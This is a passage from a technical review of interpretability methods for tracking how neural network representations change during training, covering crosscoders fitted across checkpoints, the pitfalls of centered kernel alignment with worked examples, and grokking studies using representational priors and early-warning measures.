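| 1 billion and 4 billion | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 4 billion and 286 billion | 0.78 | 0.94 |

These are rank correlations averaged over four types of agreement. The high values in the last column mainly confirm that the gradient estimates are accurate, since those estimates approximate the same effects that removal measures. The other column is more useful for judging when a feature matters. Decoder norms are a fair guide to this, but a poorer one for the earliest pair, where the correlation for one type of sentence was only 0.32.

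### From word fragments to grammatical categories

The researchers described the most important features by reading the texts that activated them most, without seeing the RelIE values. The shares below are for 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

| Feature responds to | Share at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53, 0.33, 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55, 0.10, 0.34 |
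| Plural nouns for people | 0.02, 0.68, 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00, 0.18, 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 |

As training progressed, the model relied less on features for particular words and fragments and more on features for grammatical categories. This shift continued after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had levelled off. Several of the features specific to the final checkpoint didn't fit the trend, as they detected line breaks or first names.

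BLOOM, a multilingual model, changed in a similar way. Many early features responded to only one language, and later ones more often covered several. The overlap between the top features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion tokens and was much higher by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the other languages. Inaba and colleagues found a similar dip and recovery in their English and Japanese model using separate SAEs, which makes the pattern more credible. Five of the six top features specific to BLOOM's last checkpoint had no clear interpretation, which is roughly what the work of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues would suggest.

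These crosscoders use the standard penalty that caused trouble in Gemma. RelIE doesn't solve the problem, because a feature whose decoder norm has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint also has zero effect there. The researchers' list may include an example. When they compared 1 billion with 4 billion tokens, a feature for plural nouns in computer code appeared to be new at 4 billion. When they compared 4 billion with 286 billion, a feature with almost the same description appeared to be new at 286 billion. The two features may differ in ways the descriptions don't capture, but decoupling would produce the same result. Running Minder's ratio test on such features would help distinguish these explanations.

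### Features that fade

Crosscoders can also help explain why a network loses an ability. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, trained an image classifier on five tasks in sequence and fitted a crosscoder to the checkpoints saved after each task. A network could forget a task because the task's features became weaker or overlapped more with others, or because the output layer no longer used them correctly.

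Overlap stayed fairly stable while the decoder norms of old features fell. The researchers then built new output layers to match the changed feature directions. If the old output layers had been misreading the features, this should have restored accuracy, but it did so only for the first task, so weaker features were the more likely cause. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and warn against treating crosscoder features as ground truth. The same approach could help in studying in-context learning that fades, where it is often unclear whether the relevant features have disappeared or later layers have stopped using them.

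### A dictionary for the readout

*Learning to Read Out* applies the same idea to weights. The researchers took the readout's rows at 32 checkpoints, one row per token, and fitted a crosscoder to them, so each feature describes a group of tokens whose rows move along a common direction. The method needs no text, and the decoder norm determines how far the feature shifts its tokens' scores for a given hidden state.

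The dictionaries explained between 81% and 92% of the variance in the rows of three Pythia models and OLMo 2 7B, but explained variance doesn't measure how much of a model's behaviour is preserved. With the rebuilt readout, the final Pythia-1B checkpoint gave the same top prediction as the original only 70% of the time, and its loss rose by 0.23 nats.

To find when the readout changed most, the researchers combined six measures, including changes in decoder norm and the rotation of decoder directions, into a score that is high only when several of them change together. In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. The researchers shifted each measure in time by a random amount to see how often such a peak would arise by chance. The peak stood out clearly in the two smaller models (p = 0.005) and less so in the largest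 (p = 0.04). OLMo 2 7B had a peak at 1 to 3% of its main training run, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

The rows also came to reflect word meanings around this time. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, linear probes could pick out each of 35 dictionary categories, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 50% at initialisation to 87% at the end of training.

The window overlaps the turning point that Ge and colleagues found in the middle layers. The agreement is encouraging because one study used weights and the other used hidden states, but the studies aren't fully independent, since both used the same 32 Pythia checkpoints, gate and type of penalty. In measures that involved no dictionary, the readout moved the most between steps 128 and 512, which is slightly earlier.

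The learning-rate warm-up also ends inside the window. But at least in the researchers' 31-million-parameter models, halving the warm-up from 1,430 to 715 steps didn't change when the typical readout feature peaked, while changing the readout's learning rate did.

### What a shared code can hide

All these results assume that a numbered feature represents the same concept at every checkpoint. Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder is unlikely to merge unrelated concepts into one feature. If a feature represented plural nouns early in training and line breaks later, it would fire on both throughout and add errors at every checkpoint.

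This is convincing for concepts that rarely occur together, but less so for related ones. A feature for the ending "-ists" and a later one for plural nouns that describe people would fire on many of the same words, so merging them would raise the crosscoder's loss only slightly. Ge and colleagues point out that the texts activating each feature have a consistent theme. But those texts come from the shared activations, so they are the same for every checkpoint and can't show whether the feature's meaning has changed.

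The shared activations also make it hard to detect changes in when a feature fires. SAE-Track's "firm" feature, for example, gradually narrowed to companies. Suppose a crosscoder represents it with one feature that fires equally on "hold firm" and "oil firm", and the two phrases are equally common. If the later model has the concept at strength 1 for "oil firm" and 0 for "hold firm", the later decoder norm that minimises squared error is 0.5. The feature appears to have lost half its strength, but it has only become more selective and is as strong as before for companies.

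Alternatively, the crosscoder could use one feature for companies, which persists, and another for "hold firm", which disappears. That description is accurate, but it would look as if the model had lost a concept instead of narrowing one. The gate that Ge and colleagues use helps only a little. It can switch off a feature's weaker activations at a checkpoint where the feature's norm is small, but it can't change which inputs activate the feature most.

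Even with BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues say they can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an older one that now fires on different inputs. Fitting a separate SAE to each checkpoint, or probing for the feature on new text, could help tell the two apart.

### Which checkpoints go into the dictionary

Because the encoder adds up contributions from every checkpoint, a few of them could largely determine when a feature fires. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 study of crosscoders that span the layers of a model, found that only one or two layers on average drove each feature's activation, even though decoder norms were spread evenly across the layers. If checkpoints behave the same way, a feature could have a large decoder norm at step 1,000 while its activations depend almost entirely on the finished model. Removing each checkpoint's contribution to the encoder in turn would show whether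 this happens.

There is little sign so far that late checkpoints dominate. In Ge and colleagues' study, 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 7% of training, and all have the same average norm. Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's hidden states with the crosscoder's reconstructions, and the loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The comparison isn't quite fair because the early models had a higher loss to begin with, but the final checkpoint clearly wasn't the best reconstructed.

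The choice of checkpoints can still change the results. In the main readout dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers fitted a new dictionary using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02%. Removing the steps before 256 from the original curves still gave 25%, so the difference came from refitting the dictionary, not from the missing steps.

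The strength of the penalty had a similar effect. In one set of Pythia-160M dictionaries, raising it sixfold cut the share of early-decaying features from about 46% to 7% and raised the share that lasted throughout training from under 1% to 83%. Yet the main reorganisation fell between steps 512 and 1,600 in 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries, and in the next window in the other. The date of a broad change in the readout is therefore much more reliable than any count of features that appeared, lasted or faded.

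## Centered kernel alignment between checkpoints

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the hidden states of two checkpoints together, rather than one feature at a time as a crosscoder does, and gives a single score from 0 to 1. Researchers use it to find when a network's representations changed and in which layers, because it needs no labels or dictionary and they don't have to choose a property to look for. But the score doesn't always fall when something important changes, and it can fall when nothing important has changed.

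### From hidden states to a score

Suppose we run the same n inputs through two checkpoints. Let X hold the first checkpoint's hidden states, with one row per input, and let Y hold the second's. We subtract the average row from each matrix, which is the centering. We then compute the similarity of every pair of inputs within each checkpoint:

K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

The entry K_ij is the dot product of the hidden states for inputs i and j. CKA treats K and L as two long lists of n² numbers and takes the cosine between them:

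CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is high if pairs of inputs that are similar at one checkpoint are also similar at the other. The same number can be written as

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

This form shows that the score can't be negative. It also takes less memory and compute when there are many inputs. For 100,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, K has 10 billion entries and XᵀY has 17 million.

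Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, developed the centered score to choose similarity functions for classifiers. In one of their examples, all inputs with one label sit at (−1, 0) and all inputs with the other label sit at (1, 0), so the arrangement matches the labels perfectly. Adding 1 to every dot product lowers the uncentered score to 0.71 when the two groups are the same size, while the centered score stays at 1. With hidden states, the uncentered score is often too high instead. If every hidden state shares a component ten times as long as the part that distinguishes the inputs, the uncentered score is above 0.99 for any two networks. Simon Kornblith and colleagues applied the centered score to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

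### What the score ignores

Rotating all the hidden states leaves every dot product unchanged, so it doesn't affect CKA. In the earlier probing example, a 90-degree rotation reduced an old probe's accuracy to chance, but CKA between the two checkpoints would be 1. Making every hidden state three times as long multiplies K by nine, a factor that cancels in the formula.

Stretching only some directions does change the score. Take four inputs and three ways of dividing them into pairs.

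| Input | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Each column has length 1 and sums to zero, and any two columns are perpendicular. Suppose the hidden states are X = [10u, v] at one checkpoint and Y = [10u, w] at the next. Then

K = 100uuᵀ + vvᵀ and L = 100uuᵀ + wwᵀ

K and L overlap only in the u term, so ⟨K, L⟩ = 100² = 10,000. Each matrix has length √10,001, so CKA is 10,000/10,001 ≈ 0.9999, even though the network has replaced v with w. A linear probe for v works perfectly on X, whose second coordinate is v, but fails completely on Y, because no weighted sum of u and w correlates with v.

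If u has strength s instead of 10, CKA is s⁴/(s⁴ + 1).

| Strength of u | Share of variance along u | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.9999 |

CKA multiplies the variances of the directions it compares, so high-variance directions count for even more than their share of the variance. A language model may represent grammatical number or task identity in only a few low-variance directions, so either could appear or disappear between checkpoints while CKA stays close to 1.

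The score can also fall when no information has changed. Comparing [u, v] with [10u, v] gives a CKA of 0.71, although a linear probe can decode the same things from both. If the next layer divides the first coordinate by 10, the network's outputs are identical too. MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed this in real networks in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022) by changing CKA substantially while barely changing the networks' behavior.

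### Chance levels and dominant inputs

Two unrelated networks don't score zero. If their hidden states vary at random over D equally strong directions, the expected CKA is about

D / (n + D)

Unrelated networks have a CKA score of 0.01 with 100 directions and 10,000 inputs, but 0.17 with only 500 inputs. With 1,000 directions and 500 inputs, the score reaches 0.67, which could look like strong agreement. The bias comes largely from the diagonals of the similarity matrices K and L, where each input is compared with itself. Debiased versions of CKA leave out the diagonals and adjust the remaining terms, so that unrelated networks score about zero on average and sometimes slightly below it.

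A few inputs with unusually long hidden states can also determine the result. Suppose two unrelated networks have hidden states of length 1 for 1,000 inputs, spread over 100 directions. Their CKA is about 0.09. If one input's hidden state is ten times as long in both networks, CKA rises to about 0.48, and if it is 30 times as long, to about 0.97, even though the other 999 inputs are still arranged in unrelated ways.

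In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), Thao Nguyen, Maithra Raghu and Simon Kornblith describe a case of this in large image classifiers. Many consecutive layers looked nearly identical under CKA, which they traced to a small group of images that shared a simple feature, such as background colour. A quick check for this problem is to recompute CKA without the inputs whose hidden states have the largest norms.

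### Maps of a training run

Researchers can follow a whole run by computing CKA between every pair of checkpoints at one layer and displaying the results as a grid. Pythia's 154 checkpoints give 11,781 pairs per layer. In this invented run, the arrangement of the inputs in the hidden states is different at the end than at the start.

| | Step 100 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
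| **Step 100** | 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Step 1,000** | 0.98 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| **Step 10,000** | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.98 |
| **Step 100,000** | 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1 |

The two blocks of high values mark periods of little change, and the boundary between them shows that the reorganisation happened between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The map can't show whether it was sudden. Blocks also depend on checkpoint spacing, since a slow drift looks like stability when checkpoints are close together and like a jump when they are far apart.

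The last column gives each checkpoint's similarity to the final one. Many studies plot only this column, as a curve, which is easier to read but contains less information. As with SAE-Track's decoder directions, the curve has to end at 1, so a rise isn't by itself evidence of convergence. Two checkpoints can also be equally similar to the final one without being similar to each other.

### How similar two runs normally are

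A CKA of 0.8 between two checkpoints means little without other scores to compare it with. Scores vary greatly even between finished models trained on the same data. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained small transformers on artificial grammars, including one that generates simplified Python code. They first trained some of the models on only part of the grammar. For each setting, they trained 30 models from different random seeds and averaged CKA over all 435 pairs.

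| Model and length of early training | Attention layers: full grammar only → part first | MLP layers: full grammar only → part first |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 10 epochs | 0.258 → 0.281 | 0.535 → 0.534 |
| Two layers, 20 epochs | 0.249 → 0.303 | 0.535 → 0.511 |
| Four layers, 10 epochs | 0.249 → 0.323 | 0.469 → 0.491 |

Learning part of the grammar first made the attention outputs more alike across seeds, even though those models spent fewer epochs on the full grammar. The similarity of the MLP outputs hardly changed, so the effect doesn't extend to all of the models' representations. The 435 pairs come from the same 30 models, which makes the averages less certain than they would be with 435 independent pairs. Schulz and colleagues note that CKA can't identify which features the models share.

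Park found much higher values in the transformers that learned to answer geometric questions about cities. Models trained on two or three kinds of question reached an average CKA of about 0.85 in the middle layers, even when the two models being compared had no kind of question in common. Models trained on a single kind varied considerably from seed to seed. A score of 0.5 would therefore be high for the attention layers of the grammar models but low for the city models trained on more than one kind of question.

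*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) makes the best use of a baseline. The study adapted a BERT-style model to French medical text. One version was trained to fill in hidden words throughout, while another was trained mostly to predict the next word before returning to hidden words. The two versions differed by 56.5%, measured as 1 − CKA. But two hidden-word models trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in random seed, also differed by 49.7%.

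Averaged over the network, the change of task added little to the effect of the seed, but in the lowest eight layers it made 5 to 44 times as much difference as the seed. Such ratios can be large even when both differences are tiny. To test whether the lower layers mattered, Touchent and de la Clergerie froze them during the next-word phase. The average score on eight medical tasks fell from 61.6% to 59.3%, close to the 58.9% of the model that had only filled in hidden words. Freezing the middle layers instead left the score at 61.2%. CKA suggested examining the lower layers, and freezing them showed that changes there were necessary for the improvement.

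### Drift after pretraining

CKA is also common in studies of how further training changes a trained model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on answers supplied by others. They chose models with similar accuracy on the new task and used CKA to compare each one's representations with the original model's on unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

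These numbers come from a variant called CKNNA, which counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models, so they can't be compared directly with ordinary CKA scores. CKNNA doesn't solve the problem of dominant directions either. It gives exactly 1 in the four-input example with one neighbour per input.

The difference between 0.94 and 0.56 is large, but it may not explain why supervised fine-tuning also made the models forget more of their earlier skills. In a small image experiment, the distance between old and new hidden states explained only 52 to 55% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in the model's output probabilities on the new task explained 96%. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test CKNNA as a predictor. They also found that models forgot less after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning when the fine-tuning answers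 were chosen to stay close to the original model's outputs, so the training data mattered more than the method.

Further training can change a model's representations considerably, even on ordinary data. In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) continued training Llama 3 8B on sentences with some words replaced by more general ones, such as "coach" by "professional". They trained control models on the original sentences, repeated the same number of times. The table gives the final-layer CKA between the trained models and the original Llama 3 8B.

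| Words replaced | Control | Replacements chosen in context | Replacements from a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0.821 | 0.805 | 0.763 |
| Verbs | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.817 |
| Adjectives | 0.799 | 0.789 | 0.783 |
| All three | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.728 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.786 | 0.773 |

CKA fell from 1 to 0.773 with the new vocabulary, but it also fell to 0.796 in the control column, so most of the drop can't be attributed to the new vocabulary. Replacing all three kinds of word seems to change the model most, but the control for that condition also drifted furthest. More drift did not mean better results, since replacing verbs gave the most consistent gains on other tasks and left the model closest to where it started.

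None of these studies measured CKA while in-context learning was forming. Doing so would require carefully chosen prompts. In the two-layer network that switches from in-context learning to memorised labels, CKA between a second-layer head's outputs before and after the switch would probably be high on ordinary training prompts, but it should be lower on prompts with swapped labels.

### Injecting structure into a network before it groks

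Grokking offers a stronger test because researchers can specify the arrangement a successful network needs. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (July 2026), Howe pushed networks toward different arrangements and recorded which networks generalised. Each was a one-layer transformer trained for up to 50,000 epochs on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the possible pairs.

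Howe added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the hidden states of inputs in the same group and pushes the rest apart. For an input i with the group partners P(i), it is

−(1/|P(i)|) Σ_q log [exp(z_i · z_q / 0.1) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / 0.1)]

where z is a projected hidden state scaled to length 1, q runs over the partners, and a runs over all other inputs. Suppose an input has one partner with a similarity of 0.5 and two non-partners with similarities of 0.3 and 0. The loss is 0.13. Raising the partner's similarity to 0.8 cuts it to 0.007.

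The groups came in three kinds.

- **True:** pairs with the same sum, a + b mod 97, which is the answer the network has to give.
- **Related:** pairs with the same difference, a − b mod 97. This is the wrong grouping for addition, but it uses the same ingredients, since cos(w(a − b)) differs from cos(w(a + b)) only in the sign of one term.
- **Random:** arbitrary groups of the same sizes, which a network can only memorise.

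The contrastive loss also made the weights two to three times as large, and weight size is known to affect how long grokking takes. Howe therefore added a control without the contrastive loss. It started from the same weights and used the same training pairs as a true-group run, but after every step Howe rescaled its weights to match the total size recorded in that run.

| Training | Runs that generalised | Median epoch | Fastest run |
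|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 19,950 | 5,500 |
| True groups | 22 of 30 | 24,400 to 33,325, depending on strength | 2,000 |
| Related groups | 14 of 15 | 25,200 | 12,950 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | None | None |
| Matched weight size, no groups | 0 of 15 | None | None |

The clearest result is that random groups prevented generalisation and related groups did not, even though both groupings are wrong for addition and both kinds of run used the same form of loss. Generalisation seems to depend on whether a network can represent the groups with the same features it needs for addition. Howe also reports a follow-up with groups based on the size of the numbers, which periodic features can't express, and 1 of 15 runs generalised. However, the paper's limitations section still lists that experiment as future work.

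The evidence that true groups speed up grokking is more mixed. The fastest true-group run took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for ordinary training from the same seed. But every ordinary run generalised, while eight of the true-group runs didn't, and the median time to generalise was longer with true groups at all three strengths. In seed-by-seed comparisons, the strongest setting took a median of 0.80 times as long as ordinary training, and the two weaker settings took longer.

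Howe attributes the slow runs to weight growth and tested this by limiting the size of the weights. In the most informative version, the network kept the true groups while its weight size followed that of an ordinary run from the same seed. All ten runs generalised, with a median speedup of 6.6 times. Since weight size was the same in both kinds of run, this is good evidence that the correct arrangement speeds up learning. Fixing the weight size at a lower constant raised the speedup to 8.6 times, though part of that gain could come from the smaller weights alone.

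Howe concludes from these results that the delay in grokking is the time it takes the right structure to form. The experiments support the narrower claim that imposing a compatible structure can shorten the delay and imposing an incompatible one can prevent generalisation. They don't show what determines the length of the delay when no structure is imposed. Howe worked alone, on one small task and one architecture. The 30 true-group runs reuse ten seeds, so they are not 30 independent tests.

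### A network that resembles its own final state

Howe measured CKA between each checkpoint and the same run's last checkpoint. The control with matched weight size scored high on this measure, although it never generalised.

This is because the control's last checkpoint is itself a memorising network. Rescaling the weights made its output scores so large that it became more than 99% confident in its answers. The training signal for each possible answer is the predicted probability minus the correct one, which almost vanishes once a network is confident and right on its training pairs. The hidden states stopped changing, so each checkpoint resembled the last one. CKA also ignores uniform scaling, so growth in the hidden states alone wouldn't have lowered the score.

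Using a different network that had generalised as the reference would cause another problem. In an idealised solution that places the answers on a circle, the similarity of answers c and c′ at frequency k is cos(2πk(c − c′)/p). For two different frequencies, the products of these similarities sum to zero over all pairs of answers. Two networks that both solve the task perfectly would therefore have a CKA of 0 if they shared no frequencies. If each used five equally strong frequencies and they shared one, the CKA would be 0.2. Comparing a run with its own final state avoids this problem, but the result then depends on what that final state is.

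Two other measures show what happened in the control. One is the share of the embedding's Fourier power in its eight strongest frequencies. An even spread across all 48 frequencies would give 17%, and a network with a few dominant frequencies gets close to 100%. In the control, this share stayed at the level typical of memorisation. The other is the average cosine similarity between held-out inputs with the same answer, minus the average between inputs with different answers. This gap didn't open in the control either.

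In the true-group runs, the cosine gap began to open thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. Howe reports that none of the 95 runs generalised until the gap had passed 0.05, Fourier power had passed 45%, or both. But these thresholds were low, and only 51 runs generalised at all, so the other 44 met the condition automatically. The result supports the view that some structure forms before accuracy becomes high, but it doesn't show exactly when either happens.

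### Measures that need no final checkpoint

Researchers can measure a checkpoint's similarity to the final state only after training ends. They can instead compare the checkpoint with the correct answers at any step, which turns CKA into the kernel-label alignment that Chou and colleagues used.

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a similar measure designed to give early warning of grokking. The inter/intra-class distance ratio compares the distance between groups of inputs with the spread inside each group:

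ILDR = (average squared distance between class centres) / (average squared distance of inputs from their own class centre)

If the class centres are on average a squared distance of 4 apart and inputs lie a squared distance of 2 from their own centre, the ratio is 2. If those values change to 6 and 1, the ratio rises to 6. Like CKA, the ratio ignores rotation and uniform scaling. Golwala computes it on held-out inputs, so memorising the training data can't raise it directly. The warning comes when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

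In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the warning came an average of 950 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, with a standard deviation of 250 steps. A warning based on falling weight size came an average of 450 steps too late. Other tasks had one run each.

| Task | Test accuracy passes 95% | ILDR warning | Weight-size warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | step 4,400 | step 4,000 | step 5,100 |
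| Multiplication | step 3,900 | step 3,500 | step 4,600 |
| Division | step 9,100 | step 6,200 | step 9,800 |
| Combining rearrangements of five objects | step 20,200 | step 5,400 | step 7,600 |

The lead ranges from 400 to 14,800 steps, so we can't use the warning to predict when generalisation will arrive. In the last task, weight size also gave plenty of warning. An accuracy of 95% marks the end of the rise, so some warnings may come when accuracy is already climbing. Anyone with labelled held-out inputs can plot the test loss instead. A fairer test would compare ILDR with the first clear fall in that loss.

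Effective dimension needs no labels at all. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, computes the variance μ_i of the hidden states along each of their principal directions, and then

D = (Σ μ_i)² / Σ μ_i²

Like the effective rank in the grammar experiments, D estimates how many directions are in use, so four directions with variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give a D of only 1.06. The chance-level formula for CKA should also use this D when directions have unequal variances. If D falls from 100 to 10 during training, the CKA expected between unrelated networks on 500 inputs falls from 0.17 to 0.02. A change in dimension alone can therefore cause part of a change in CKA.

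In a multi-layer perceptron learning modular addition, Kazanskii found that the effective dimension fell before the network generalised, but it is unclear how long before. Kazanskii describes the dimension as staying high for most of training and collapsing sharply near the transition. A later analysis defines collapse as the deepest layer losing half of its initial dimension. By that definition, collapse comes at 15,000 to 25,000 steps and generalisation only at about 250,000 to 500,000. Both descriptions could be true if the dimension fell in stages, but then the timing of the collapse depends on the threshold.

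Kazanskii also tried to control the dimension by penalising the variance outside the d strongest directions, starting once the network had fitted its training data. In the best setting, the network then generalised after about 7,000 steps, down from an average of 362,000. Starting the penalty at step 500 or 1,000 made the runs slower and less predictable than starting between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

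A speedup of this size shows that the penalty matters, but not that it works by lowering dimension. A network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its hidden states, which leaves D unchanged. The best average result came with d = 64, the weakest compression tested, while limits of eight or fewer made generalisation slower and less reliable. This may be because the network needs room for several frequencies, since each frequency's circle takes two directions and five frequencies take ten. To separate the two explanations, Kazanskii could penalise the total variance equally in every direction and see whether the networks generalise just as early.
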